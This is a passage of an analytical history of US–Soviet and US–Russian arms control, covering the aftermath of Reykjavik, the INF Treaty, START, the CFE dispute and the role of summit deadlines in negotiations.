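No member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was at Reykjavik, and Reagan had not consulted them about the plan to abolish ballistic missiles within ten years. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, told him in late October that the plan carried high risks for national security. Because NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces, the Chiefs warned that the United States would need to spend much more on conventional forces if it gave up its ballistic missiles.

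On 3 November Reagan signed a directive that kept the goal of eliminating ballistic missiles but left out what he and Shultz had said about eliminating all nuclear weapons. The plan's main sponsor in the White House, national security adviser John Poindexter, soon resigned over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret operation to sell arms to Iran and fund rebels in Nicaragua. Before Reagan met the Joint Chiefs of Staff in December, National Security Council staff drafted a statement for him describing what he had told Gorbachev, but the official who prepared the meeting did not pass it on.

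European leaders learned of the proposals only after the summit. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had a particular reason for alarm because Britain was buying American Trident missiles for its own submarines. On 15 November she met Reagan at Camp David. Their statement gave priority to an INF agreement, a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons and a ban on chemical weapons. It reaffirmed NATO's need for nuclear deterrence and left out the abolition of ballistic missiles. Reagan also confirmed the sale of Trident. Thatcher thus helped to preserve the terms agreed at Reykjavik by Sunday lunchtime and to set aside the proposals Reagan and Gorbachev discussed that afternoon.

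Gorbachev also met resistance from his generals. The General Staff had drafted his January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and its chief had negotiated for him in Iceland. Yet by December Gorbachev was complaining that his generals were "hissing among themselves" about disarmament.

### Was it a reckless near-miss?

James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, accused the administration of abandoning decades of deterrence policy without consulting Congress or the allies. Nixon later wrote that no summit since Yalta in 1945 had threatened Western interests so much. They were right about the procedure. Specialists were in the building, as they had not been at Moscow in 1972, but they had no time to study what a world without ballistic missiles would require, and the people who would have had to defend it were not there.

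It is less clear that a deal was near. Even if Reagan had accepted the word "laboratory", the two texts still differed over bombers and cruise missiles in the second five years and over the right to deploy defences afterwards. The two sides seemed to agree on the ten-year pledge, but that agreement was also unstable. Within three weeks, the State Department instructed the American delegation that the pledge would not stop either country from withdrawing for reasons of supreme national interest. Kampelman had raised this problem during the night, saying he could not tell senators that the country had tied its hands whatever happened.

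Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told Nitze that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". The Soviet proposals did too. A signature at Reykjavik would therefore have begun a long negotiation, and the Joint Chiefs, the allies and the Senate would have had many chances to stop it. The greater risk was that Reagan would make a promise he could not keep, which Putnam describes as involuntary defection, rather than that the United States would have no missiles in 1996.

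### What Reykjavik added to START

The more favourable view is that the meeting revealed Soviet concessions that later treaties could build on. Wilson writes in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume VI, Soviet Union* that the two leaders "propelled" the negotiation of the INF Treaty and START. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, Nazarkin (2024) credits Reykjavik and three other summits of the 1980s with halting a dangerous decline in relations.

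Much of the START content predated the summit. Time's *Reagan Makes a New Offer*, published before the 1985 Geneva summit, reported that both sides were discussing a limit of 6,000 nuclear "charges", though they defined it differently. The Soviet total included American forward-based aircraft and intermediate-range missiles, which Gorbachev dropped from the count at Reykjavik. The limit of 1,600 was also a Soviet proposal, which Reagan accepted on the first afternoon. A report in Papers Past shows that Nitze's team had met Karpov's for talks outside Moscow in August.

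Rowny says that he had already discussed the idea behind the bomber rule with two Soviet officials in September. His account does not quite match the rule agreed at Reykjavik, which counted each cruise missile on a bomber, whereas he describes counting them all as one warhead. But if his account is broadly right, officials had found the solution before the leaders met.

At the summit, negotiators could get decisions quickly from the leaders themselves. Akhromeyev could put a question to Gorbachev in the middle of the night and return with an answer, which might have taken months in Geneva. But the agreement was fragile. On 15 October, according to the American instructions, Soviet negotiators again proposed a 50 per cent cut in each category, despite the night's bargain. The two governments did not sign START until 1991, so Reykjavik probably led to earlier agreement on the treaty's central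 numbers without settling the rest of it.

### From the package to the INF Treaty

The case for Reykjavik is stronger on INF. In earlier talks in Washington, Karpov had proposed leaving 100 warheads on each side in Europe. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev agreed to zero, dropped the demand about British and French forces, and accepted a deep cut in Asia. He had prepared the first two concessions in Moscow and made the third to Reagan in person. The experts also made progress on verification. Akhromeyev accepted in principle data exchanges, observation of missile destruction, and inspections of the remaining missiles, although Moscow had already agreed that September, in a European accord, to inspections of military exercises.

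But Gorbachev insisted on a package, so none of this could take effect without a deal on SDI. American officials complained that this was a step backwards, because the two leaders had agreed at Geneva in 1985 to seek a separate INF agreement. If he had kept to that, he and Reagan could have left Iceland with the outline of an INF treaty.

Gorbachev separated INF from the package on 28 February 1987. His scientists had told him that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had publicly urged him two weeks earlier to untie the package. Reagan had refused for months to trade SDI for anything, and Iran-Contra was weakening him and leaving less time to reach agreement. Reykjavik had shown Gorbachev that Reagan would accept an INF agreement on known terms, though nothing said there required Gorbachev to change course. The meeting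 had also made it hard for him to offer less. "We cannot go below Reykjavik," he told Chernyaev in November 1986.

The final terms went further than those of Reykjavik. In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads in Asia, which made verification simpler because any missile found would be a violation. The INF Treaty, which he and Reagan signed that December, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered many of the shorter-range missiles that Gorbachev had offered only to freeze at Reykjavik, and it placed no limits on SDI.

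## Baker, Shevardnadze and the agreements of 1989 to 1991

After the INF Treaty, START was still stuck on the dispute that had ended the Reykjavik summit. In Washington in December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev told their negotiators to work out a commitment to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" for an unspecified period. Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet START delegation, calls this a "lip-stick compromise", because each government kept its own interpretation of the treaty. Reagan left office without a START agreement, and George H. W. Bush spent five months reviewing American policy before talks resumed in June 1989.

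Over the next eighteen months Secretary of State James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze did much of the high-level bargaining that Kissinger and Dobrynin had once done in secret. Both governments knew the two men were meeting, and their arms control experts usually came with them.

### Private talks and working groups

Shevardnadze had worked in much the same way with Shultz. According to the State Department record of one of their meetings, General William Burns and the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov discussed a disputed radar at length, and Burns then joined the ministers to report. Baker kept this system. Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew led the American experts, and Marshal Akhromeyev, by then an adviser to Gorbachev, often led the Soviet ones.

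The State Department record of an April 1990 session in Washington shows how the groups worked. Richard Burt, who led the American START delegation, told the ministers that he and Nazarkin had listed 32 issues to resolve in Geneva before the next ministerial meeting in May. He expected the list to make officials in both capitals send guidance faster.

Burt and Nazarkin were in the room when the ministers set their priorities. Even when Baker and Shevardnadze met privately in Moscow that May, each had a note-taker and an interpreter. Kissinger, by contrast, had hidden his talks from Gerard Smith in 1971.

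### Wyoming, September 1989

Shevardnadze arrived in Washington in September 1989 with a nine-page letter from Gorbachev to Bush. He and Baker then flew to Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Baker told allied governments that the two men had discussed conditions inside the Soviet Union during the four-and-a-half-hour flight, according to a record from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1989). Shevardnadze, a Georgian, spoke about how hard it was to hold the country together. He called decades of central control "unnatural", according to a book on Baker from Archway Publishing.

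Gorbachev's letter was ambiguous about whether START still had to wait for an agreement on missile defence. When Baker asked, Shevardnadze said it did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. Shevardnadze also offered to deal with sea-launched cruise missiles in a separate agreement. Karpov told reporters that Moscow could accept some tests in space if the two sides agreed on a list, a middle position that nobody had explored at Reykjavik.

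By the end of the meeting the ministers were describing the main Soviet concession differently. Shevardnadze said Moscow kept the right to leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, while Baker called the concession unconditional. The Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession* explains that Baker was relaxed about this because the draft START treaty already let either country withdraw on six months' notice for reasons of supreme national interest. Moscow could therefore leave whether or not the concession was conditional. Bush could now complete START without first settling the argument over SDI, though he might later have to choose between the treaty and the more ambitious space tests.

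Nazarkin says he suggested this solution to Shevardnadze in February 1986. Moscow would drop its demand for a legally binding promise on the ABM Treaty and simply state that it would leave START if Washington violated the treaty. Shevardnadze took notes but did not react. Three and a half years later, the idea was in the Soviet delegation's instructions for Wyoming. The concession therefore came from Moscow, where at least one official had been considering it since before Reykjavik, and Baker established what it meant.

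Shevardnadze also promised to dismantle a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, but this one was far inland. Gorbachev had offered in 1988 to turn it into a centre for space research. That year Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz, in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, that the most plausible solution was for Moscow to take the radar down and salvage what it could. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar had broken the treaty. The promise removed an embarrassment for Moscow, which was insisting on strict observance of a treaty it was violating.

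The two men argued for almost two hours about Afghanistan, Nicaragua and other conflicts, and ran more than an hour late while dozens of aides waited in lobbies and hallways.

The dispute over missile defence continued after the Wyoming meeting. In October 1990 Burt, in a *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, warned Baker against asking Moscow to agree explicitly that the United States could test weapons in orbit. He called this "reverse linkage", because Washington would then be the one holding up START over the ABM Treaty. Before the 1991 signing, Moscow repeated that it might withdraw from START if the ABM Treaty collapsed. It did not withdraw when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

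### Cruise missiles

In February 1990 Baker and Shevardnadze announced in Moscow that they had settled most of the rules for counting air-launched cruise missiles. By the time Shevardnadze came to Washington in April, the Soviet side had reopened them. Nazarkin's account suggests that disagreement in Moscow was the reason. On 30 March he attended a meeting of the Big Five, the Politburo commission on arms control, called mainly to discuss how to count the weapons on bombers. Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for defence, questioned whether the Soviet Union needed START at all. The commission agreed on compromise instructions, but Baklanov sent Gorbachev a separate opinion that the treaty would damage Soviet security. He later cited a *Washington Post* article about Soviet concessions as proof, but Gorbachev overruled him.

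One remaining dispute was over the range at which a cruise missile became "long-range", because the Reykjavik bomber rule counted only long-range cruise missiles individually. Moscow wanted the limit of 600 kilometres used in SALT II, which was about as far out as its fighters could intercept a bomber. Washington had asked for 1,500, then 1,000. In Moscow in May, Baker made a final offer of 800. The Americans were developing a missile called Tacit Rainbow, which Nazarkin says had that range, and did not want it counted as a nuclear weapon. Shevardnadze and Akhromeyev refused to go above 600.

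On the morning of 19 May, a few hours before Baker was due to leave, he and Shevardnadze made a deal. Baker gave a written assurance that Tacit Rainbow would never carry nuclear warheads, and accepted 600 kilometres for everything else. According to the State Department record, Shevardnadze said the letter had answered his questions about the missile's range and warhead, and dropped his other conditions. Under the final counting rule, an American bomber with long-range cruise missiles normally counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. The difference favoured the Soviet Union because its bombers had no bases near the United States and had to fly further.

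Sea-launched cruise missiles were harder to verify, and Washington would not limit them in the treaty. Nazarkin had discussed alternatives with Burt in late 1989, but their "thinking aloud" reached the *New York Times*, and Moscow reprimanded him for stepping outside his instructions. The eventual solution, a political commitment outside START, followed the same lines. Each government would declare its planned deployments every year and keep them to no more than 880 missiles.

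Baker and Shevardnadze then listed the unresolved issues, including flight tests of heavy missiles, the number of warheads on mobile missiles, and the Backfire bomber, which had also been a problem in SALT II. Baker asked for a letter on the Backfire like the one he had written on Tacit Rainbow. Shevardnadze wanted experts to write a document recording everything agreed so far, and offered to send a team to Washington the next day. Baker agreed to try but was wary, because earlier attempts to put understandings on air-launched cruise missiles into treaty language had exposed new disagreements.

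### Troops in Europe

The ministers' compromise on troops became obsolete almost at once. In January 1990 Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 195,000 troops in central Europe, and that the United States be allowed another 30,000 elsewhere on the continent. Gorbachev wanted equal totals, but Shevardnadze accepted the American terms at a conference in Ottawa in February. Within weeks Czechoslovakia and Hungary had negotiated the complete withdrawal of Soviet forces from their territory.

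By May, Baker was complaining that events were overtaking decisions the two sides had already made. He also thought Moscow had become less willing to conclude the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries were negotiating. Soviet officials wanted a limit on the army of a united Germany, and Baker urged them to finish the treaty first. Germany later promised to keep its armed forces to 370,000. The CFE Treaty limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, but set no troop ceilings.

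### What the Soviet military did to the CFE Treaty

On 18 November 1990, the day before the leaders signed the treaty in Paris, the signatories exchanged data on their forces. The Soviet figures were far lower than Western governments expected. The number of Soviet tanks in the treaty area had fallen by half since July 1988, from 41,580 to 20,694. American officials told Bush that between 20,000 and 40,000 items of equipment were missing.

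According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet diplomats explained that the army had destroyed, exported or converted some tanks and sent about 8,000 beyond the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. This broke no rule, since the treaty applied only to equipment inside the area when the leaders signed it. But by moving tanks before then, the army avoided having to destroy them under inspection. Moscow had disclosed some of this in a letter of 13 October, in which Shevardnadze gave Baker detailed figures. By January, American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items.

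The Soviet high command had also transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and given hundreds of tanks to new coastal defence units. It claimed that naval forces were exempt, which all 21 other signatories rejected. The equipment of these units, together with vehicles belonging to the missile forces and civil defence, made up almost 5,500 uncounted items. The Soviet data also implied that fewer than 1,000 sites would be open to inspection, although the chief Soviet CFE negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told his colleagues in early October to expect 1,600. Either he was misleading them, or the military had not told him what it was doing.

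In December, Marshal Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, refused to discuss changes with the American negotiator, James Woolsey. Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!", according to another Federation of American Scientists account. Shevardnadze was not at that meeting. On 20 December he resigned, warning the Soviet legislature that a dictatorship was coming. Conservatives had fiercely attacked him over arms control and the loss of Eastern Europe, so the CFE dispute was part of a larger struggle. He continued to work on START after resigning, and a Soviet diplomat delivered his last letter to Baker on the subject on 31 December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chapter 6, June–December 1990*.

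Baker's own government was not always well coordinated either. In New York in October 1990, he and Shevardnadze agreed that Moscow would halve its heavy missiles but could build new silos to replace any it had to abandon. When Burt asked why Moscow needed this right, Nazarkin hinted that it might lose access to silos in Kazakhstan, where 104 of the missiles stood. Days later in Moscow, Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary, asked Yazov about the new silos, and Yazov said he had no plans to build any. Cheney returned to Washington claiming that the Russians had deceived Baker. Yazov and Shevardnadze had to send a joint letter explaining that Moscow had no present plans to replace silos but wanted to keep the option. Nazarkin suspects that Cheney was trying to obstruct START, but Yazov had also answered without his arms control experts present.

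### How the treaties were saved

In February 1991 Baker announced that Bush would not send the CFE Treaty to the Senate until Moscow changed its position. START stalled too. The two treaties had no formal connection, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the administration saw no point in negotiating a new agreement while Moscow's compliance with an existing one was in doubt. In March Moscow offered to count half of the disputed equipment. When Shevardnadze's successor, Alexander Bessmertnykh, asked Baker to reconsider, Baker replied that 22 countries had signed the treaty and only one had changed the rules.

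Letters from Bush and further talks between Baker and Bessmertnykh did not settle the matter. In May Gorbachev sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* quotes his orders as "not to come home without this problem being resolved". Moiseyev proposed that the naval and coastal units keep their equipment, but that Moscow count it under its overall ceilings and give up an equal amount elsewhere. The missile forces could keep 1,701 personnel carriers outside the count. The Americans accepted this partly because they wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to be well guarded.

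The solution let both governments keep their interpretations of the treaty. On 14 June, at a conference of all the signatories in Vienna, Moscow made a legally binding statement outside the treaty, and the other governments accepted it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* sets out the details. Moscow had to reduce its forces by a further 933 tanks, half of them inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is not a whole number, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up. For equipment already beyond the Urals, Moscow made a separate political commitment to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks. Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained that the two largest powers were settling a treaty of 22 countries between themselves.

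In June, the deputy military chiefs could not solve a few remaining technical problems in START. One was how much a missile had to change before it counted as a new type. The Americans knew that Moscow was developing a mobile missile and wanted the treaty to treat it as an existing one. At the American ambassador's Fourth of July reception in Geneva, Nazarkin and Linton Brooks, Burt's successor, agreed that only the chiefs themselves could decide. Within hours, Brooks confirmed that General Colin Powell was available if the meeting was in Washington. Nazarkin could then tell Moscow that the idea had Powell's support. The meeting took place within days, and Nazarkin says it resolved the remaining issues, though the delegations were still finishing the treaty on 29 July.

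Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991. Within the overall ceilings agreed at Reykjavik, it limited ballistic missile warheads to 4,900 and halved the Soviet heavy missile force to 154. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, before the Senate had approved the treaty. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations, and START entered into force in December 1994.

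### Withdrawals without a treaty

In August 1991, less than three weeks after the signing, Baklanov, Yazov and other hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. For a time American officials were unsure who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* reports that this made Bush and his advisers reconsider ideas that specialists had discussed for years.

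On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its ships and take its bombers off alert. He urged Moscow to do something similar but did not wait for an answer. Koch (2018) notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that only Bush's proposals for further talks depended on Soviet agreement. Moscow and America's closest allies heard of the plan just hours before the announcement. Crews taxied the alert bombers away the next day.

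Gorbachev replied eight days later, on 5 October, with similar withdrawals of tactical weapons. He also promised to reduce Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000 under the START counting rules, 1,000 below the treaty limit, and to take 503 ICBMs off alert. *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, a CIA paper available from The Black Vault, notes that some of those missiles were already out of service. The failed coup may have helped him respond quickly, because the men who had fought hardest against arms control were now in prison.

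According to the Center for History and New Media, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges covered almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads but doubted that he could fulfil them. Neither side had the right to inspect the other, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Koch finds that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction in so short a time, though the 1991 withdrawals were not the only cause.

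The withdrawals were fast because Bush and Gorbachev could order them without a negotiation or a vote. They were also giving up weapons that had lost much of their purpose. Most of the American short-range missiles and artillery in Germany could have hit only Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO had already planned to negotiate their removal, so Bush lost little if Gorbachev did not respond. He would have lost more by giving up Trident submarines without a Soviet response, and he kept those.

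### Trust or Soviet weakness?

Moscow made most of the concessions. Soviet officials said so after the Wyoming meeting, and several American officials privately agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year*. Gorbachev had written his letter before Baker and Shevardnadze boarded the plane. He had also dropped the link between INF and missile defence in 1987, when Shultz was secretary of state. The most difficult dispute, over the CFE Treaty, ended five months after Shevardnadze resigned, when Gorbachev ordered his top general to solve it. This suggests that Soviet policy would have produced most of the same terms with a different American negotiator.

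Economic weakness does not fully explain that policy. The Soviet economy was weaker in the winter of 1990–91 than at the time of the Wyoming meeting, yet Soviet positions hardened because Gorbachev was losing authority and his generals were harder to control. Washington was under pressure too. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its START documents, Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner told Bush in February 1990 that Congress would not pay for several new missiles, large numbers of B-2 bombers or sustained work on SDI without an arms control breakthrough.

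Trust mattered more for particular bargains. Shevardnadze accepted a letter as proof that Tacit Rainbow would stay non-nuclear, where a suspicious minister might have demanded inspections and delayed the treaty. But Baker could trust Shevardnadze and still not know whether the Soviet military would accept what they agreed. Bush saw this problem, and in autumn 1990 he wrote to Gorbachev asking him to give Shevardnadze more "flexibility and authority" to settle START. The letter is published in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. By then the Soviet army had moved thousands of tanks beyond the Urals.

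## Summit dates as deadlines

Reagan and Gorbachev hoped to sign START in Moscow in 1988. Bush and Gorbachev hoped to settle its main terms in Washington in 1990, and they signed it in July 1991. Despite such delays, governments keep tying agreements to summits because they expect a fixed date to make officials decide.

### Why a date can move talks

A negotiator can usually gain by waiting, because if he holds back his last concession for another week, the other side may concede first. When the summit is about to begin, he may lose the agreement by holding back. A summit date also changes what happens inside each government. An office that dislikes a proposal can often stop it by asking for more study, but with a summit ten days away, its superiors must either take the dispute to the president or explain why he has nothing to sign. If reporters have come to watch a signing, a failure to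 agree will also be public.

Bargainers in laboratory experiments tend to wait until the deadline is near before agreeing. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) reported four experiments in which anonymous pairs, sending messages by computer, had about ten minutes to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of a cash prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. Pairs that failed to agree in time got nothing. About two in five agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and roughly half of those came in the last five seconds. Changing the prizes affected the terms of the agreements more than their timing.

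Two sides that agree just before a deadline may have reached the same agreement without it. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019), Karagözoğlu and Kocher compared bargainers under different amounts of time pressure. First proposals, concessions and settlements were similar across the groups, but bargainers with less time more often failed to reach an agreement, especially when their opening proposals had clashed.

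In these experiments, the money disappeared at the deadline. After a failed summit, the delegations can return to Geneva and keep negotiating. The leaders lose face and some time, which may give them much less reason to concede than the participants had.

### Seven target dates

| Target date | Intended agreement | Was it ready? | Later defects or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, May 1972 | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement | Finished during the summit | Errors in the signed texts; a loose limit on silos |
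| Moscow, June–July 1974 | SALT accord; test ban in principle | No SALT accord; full test-ban treaty | Test ban not in force until 1990 |
| Washington, December 1987 | INF Treaty | Last dispute settled on the day | One point clarified before the Senate vote |
| Moscow, May–June 1988 | START | No | Signed three years later |
| Washington, May–June 1990 | Main terms of START | Mostly | Treaty took another fourteen months |
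| Moscow, July 1991 | START | Two days before signing | In force only in 1994, after the Soviet collapse |
| December 2009 | New START | No | Signed in April 2010; inspections lapsed |

The leaders signed the main agreement they wanted on three of the seven dates. This is not a useful success rate, because three of the seven dates concern the same treaty and all involve the same two powers. The governments also didn't choose the dates at random. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev postponed a summit planned for February and waited until mid-July, when START was almost complete, to schedule one for the end of the month. That date was at least as much a result of progress on the treaty as a cause of its completion.

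Seven cases are enough to show that a summit does not guarantee an agreement, and that missing a summit deadline need not prevent one. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II less than five months after Nixon had left Moscow without one. The 1974 test ban is the best evidence that a date can also speed up a negotiation, because the delegations started without a draft a few weeks before Nixon arrived.

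### A treaty in five weeks

In March 1974, with a summit due in June and little progress on SALT, Brezhnev suggested to Kissinger that they ban underground nuclear tests above a certain size. Ifft was deputy to the chief American negotiator, Ambassador Walter Stoessel, at the Moscow talks that followed, which he describes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Washington had told the delegation to expect a few days of "technical discussions", but it stayed for five weeks. It held nine full meetings in the first ten days, whereas the SALT delegations in 1969 had held no more than three a week. Scientists from either side could go to a blackboard mid-meeting and argue their case.

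Ifft writes that the negotiation moved too fast for departments to fight over it as much as usual. Officials in Washington realised late that the technical talks were about to produce a treaty. Several senior people rushed to Moscow to take charge, but they never caught up with the negotiation.

One obstacle was the Soviet programme of peaceful nuclear explosions, used for jobs such as digging canals and putting out oil-well fires. A government could disguise a weapons test as a peaceful explosion. Late one night, Ifft, a colleague and the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev agreed to recommend a separate treaty on peaceful explosions, though none of them had instructions to. The Americans went straight to Stoessel, who came downstairs in his bathrobe and approved the idea. Both capitals soon accepted it.

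The delegations left the size limit to the leaders. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) favoured a limit based on seismic magnitude, with an annual quota of five tests. Moscow had also wanted a quota, for tests of up to 750 kilotons. Timerbaev, in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), repeats a story from Kissinger's former aide William Hyland. In Hyland's account, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, and Kissinger and Gromyko settled on 200. Nixon then asked for 150. Brezhnev and two colleagues left the room and came back willing to accept. When Gromyko protested that the Americans had already agreed to 200, Premier Kosygin told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not there and heard the story ten years later, but he thought it fairly reliable.

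Timerbaev also remembered that the treaty was complete before Nixon arrived, except for a blank for the number. State Department historians, who had the 1974 records, give the summit more credit. Both governments had expected only an agreement in principle. At the summit, Brezhnev offered to let observers attend peaceful explosions. When Kissinger doubted that they could finish the details in time, Kosygin told Nixon that an agreement would give him "a very strong position in public opinion". Soviet experts became more flexible once Brezhnev approved, and Kissinger and Gromyko completed the draft on 1 and 2 July. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it the next day.

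The limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, was a real restriction, since Ifft counts at least 24 larger Soviet tests between 1972 and 1976. But Kissinger had told Gromyko that Washington would not ratify the treaty without the companion agreement on peaceful explosions, which took another year and a half to conclude. The Senate then approved neither treaty, partly because of doubts about verification and partly because President Carter preferred to seek a complete test ban.

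From 1976 both governments voluntarily kept to the 150-kiloton limit. However, the treaty delayed the exchange of geological data until ratification, so each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions without information the negotiators had considered essential. American critics accused Moscow of cheating. Scientists could not settle the matter because the margin of error in their estimates extended above and below the limit. Specialists eventually accepted lower British estimates of the Soviet tests. New protocols let each side measure the other's larger explosions with a cable in a nearby hole, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

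The summit date explains why the negotiators put peaceful explosions in a second treaty, but it explains the weak verification less convincingly. Brezhnev's offer of observers did not cover weapons tests, and Moscow accepted measurements at its test sites only under Gorbachev. With more time, the delegations might have arranged to exchange the geological data at signature, which would at least have narrowed the argument.

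### The last disputes over INF

When the final round of INF talks began in April 1987, the delegations set no closing date because so much remained unsettled, according to an American history of the talks that the CIA released in 2013. In September, Shultz and Shevardnadze announced an agreement in principle and planned to set a summit date in October. Gorbachev then refused to set one, but changed his mind a week later. In late October, five weeks before the summit, 36 issues were unresolved. Two weeks later, Rowny recalled, there were 41 because the Soviet side had added new demands.

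Most of the remaining disputes concerned inspections. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), Maynard Glitman, the chief American INF negotiator, said his own side had trouble stopping because whenever it closed one loophole, it thought of another. An official at the National Security Council called this the "Fruit Loops problem", since the American proposal would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a breakfast cereal factory. A summit date is useful here because no verification system is perfect and somebody has to decide when it is good enough.

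One of the last disputes was over which containers inspectors could open. The Soviet side wanted to look into any box big enough for the smallest stage of a Pershing, but would not allow the same for the SS-20. Glitman walked out on the evening before both delegations were due to fly to Washington. His Air Force plane would wait for him, but the Soviet negotiators had a commercial flight to catch. His counterpart, Alexei Obukhov, came after him and agreed to equal treatment. The Soviet team then travelled on the American plane, where the two sides initialled some of the annexes.

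The pace was hard on the negotiators and their drafting. Glitman withdrew for a day because he feared he would hit someone. A State Department official called at four one morning to complain that the delegation was changing the text in a way that might let inspections end before the agreed thirteen years. An American visitor had also added the vague word "undertakings" to a standard clause against evading the treaty, despite Glitman's objection. His interpreter limited the damage by finding an archaic Russian word for it with a narrower meaning.

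Even after the flight, the Soviet side had not provided a promised photograph of an SS-20 outside its canister. Rowny says the State Department thought this trivial but the Defense Department did not, so Shultz took it to Reagan, who decided "no photo, no treaty". A poor copy, apparently sent by fax, arrived on the morning of the ceremony. The Los Angeles Times' *Historic Missile Treaty Signed* also reported that the photograph issue was settled only hours before the signing.

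In his *Engineer Memoirs*, published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny adds that the Soviets reopened a dispute that same morning over West German Pershing missiles stored in the United States. Frank Carlucci, the new secretary of defense, had already obtained German permission for Soviet inspectors to visit the sites, which settled the dispute. The ceremony began a few minutes late. The Soviet negotiators may have expected Reagan to give way rather than disappoint his guests, but Gorbachev was already in Washington and also risked going home without a treaty.

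The haste did less damage than these accounts might suggest. Senator Nunn objected to some of the treaty's wording, including a double negative that he thought would let Moscow keep making a key part of the SS-20. American negotiators had to return to Geneva to clarify the point with Soviet officials, whom The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls "puzzled but intensely irritated". The Senate was also slowing down as the 1988 election approached, but this time a summit date put pressure on the senators. Reagan was due in Moscow at the end of May, and they voted in time for him to exchange the ratified texts there.

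### New START after the deadline

The New START negotiations had a legal deadline because START was due to expire on 5 December 2009. In April that year President Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, told their negotiators to complete a replacement by then. In July the two presidents signed an outline in Moscow, but it gave the limit on missiles and bombers only as a range, from 500 to 1,100, so negotiators still had the hardest bargaining to do.

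The delegations did not finish in time. On 4 December the two presidents promised to keep working in the spirit of the old treaty, which lapsed the next day. American inspectors had to leave the missile factory at Votkinsk, which they had monitored since the INF Treaty. The two sides still disagreed about telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. Russia was testing new missiles and the United States was not, so Moscow thought sharing this data would mainly benefit Washington. The final treaty required exchanges on no more than five launches a year. In early 2010 Medvedev also pressed again for limits on American missile defence, and Obama refused.

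Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, four days before Obama was to host a summit on nuclear security in Washington, so a new deadline had replaced the one they missed in December. The delay left both countries without inspections for more than a year, but neither used the gap to build up its forces. The delay may have hurt Obama more in the Senate, where the vote came after the November elections and he had to promise more money for nuclear weapons. But if he had insisted on signing in December, Medvedev would have had more leverage on both telemetry and missile defence.

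### Who pays for the date

A leader who badly needs to sign an agreement may concede too much to get it. Soviet leaders clearly understood this in 1974, when Nixon was facing impeachment. A month before the summit, Brezhnev sent him a message hinting that a success in Moscow might win him support at home, and Kosygin made the same appeal in his remark about public opinion.

Yet Nixon did not make a large concession to get a SALT agreement, and he was too weak at home to make one even if he wanted to. According to the State Department study, the defense secretary had openly sided with Senator Jackson, and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the chief of naval operations, wanted the talks to stall until the government was in a better state. On the test ban, if Hyland was right, the Soviet leaders gave way on the number. In October 1987 Gorbachev withheld a summit date in the hope of getting limits on SDI,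 but he dropped the attempt within a week. Needing a summit date makes a leader vulnerable, but how much he concedes also depends on what his own government will let him give and how much the other leader wants the meeting.

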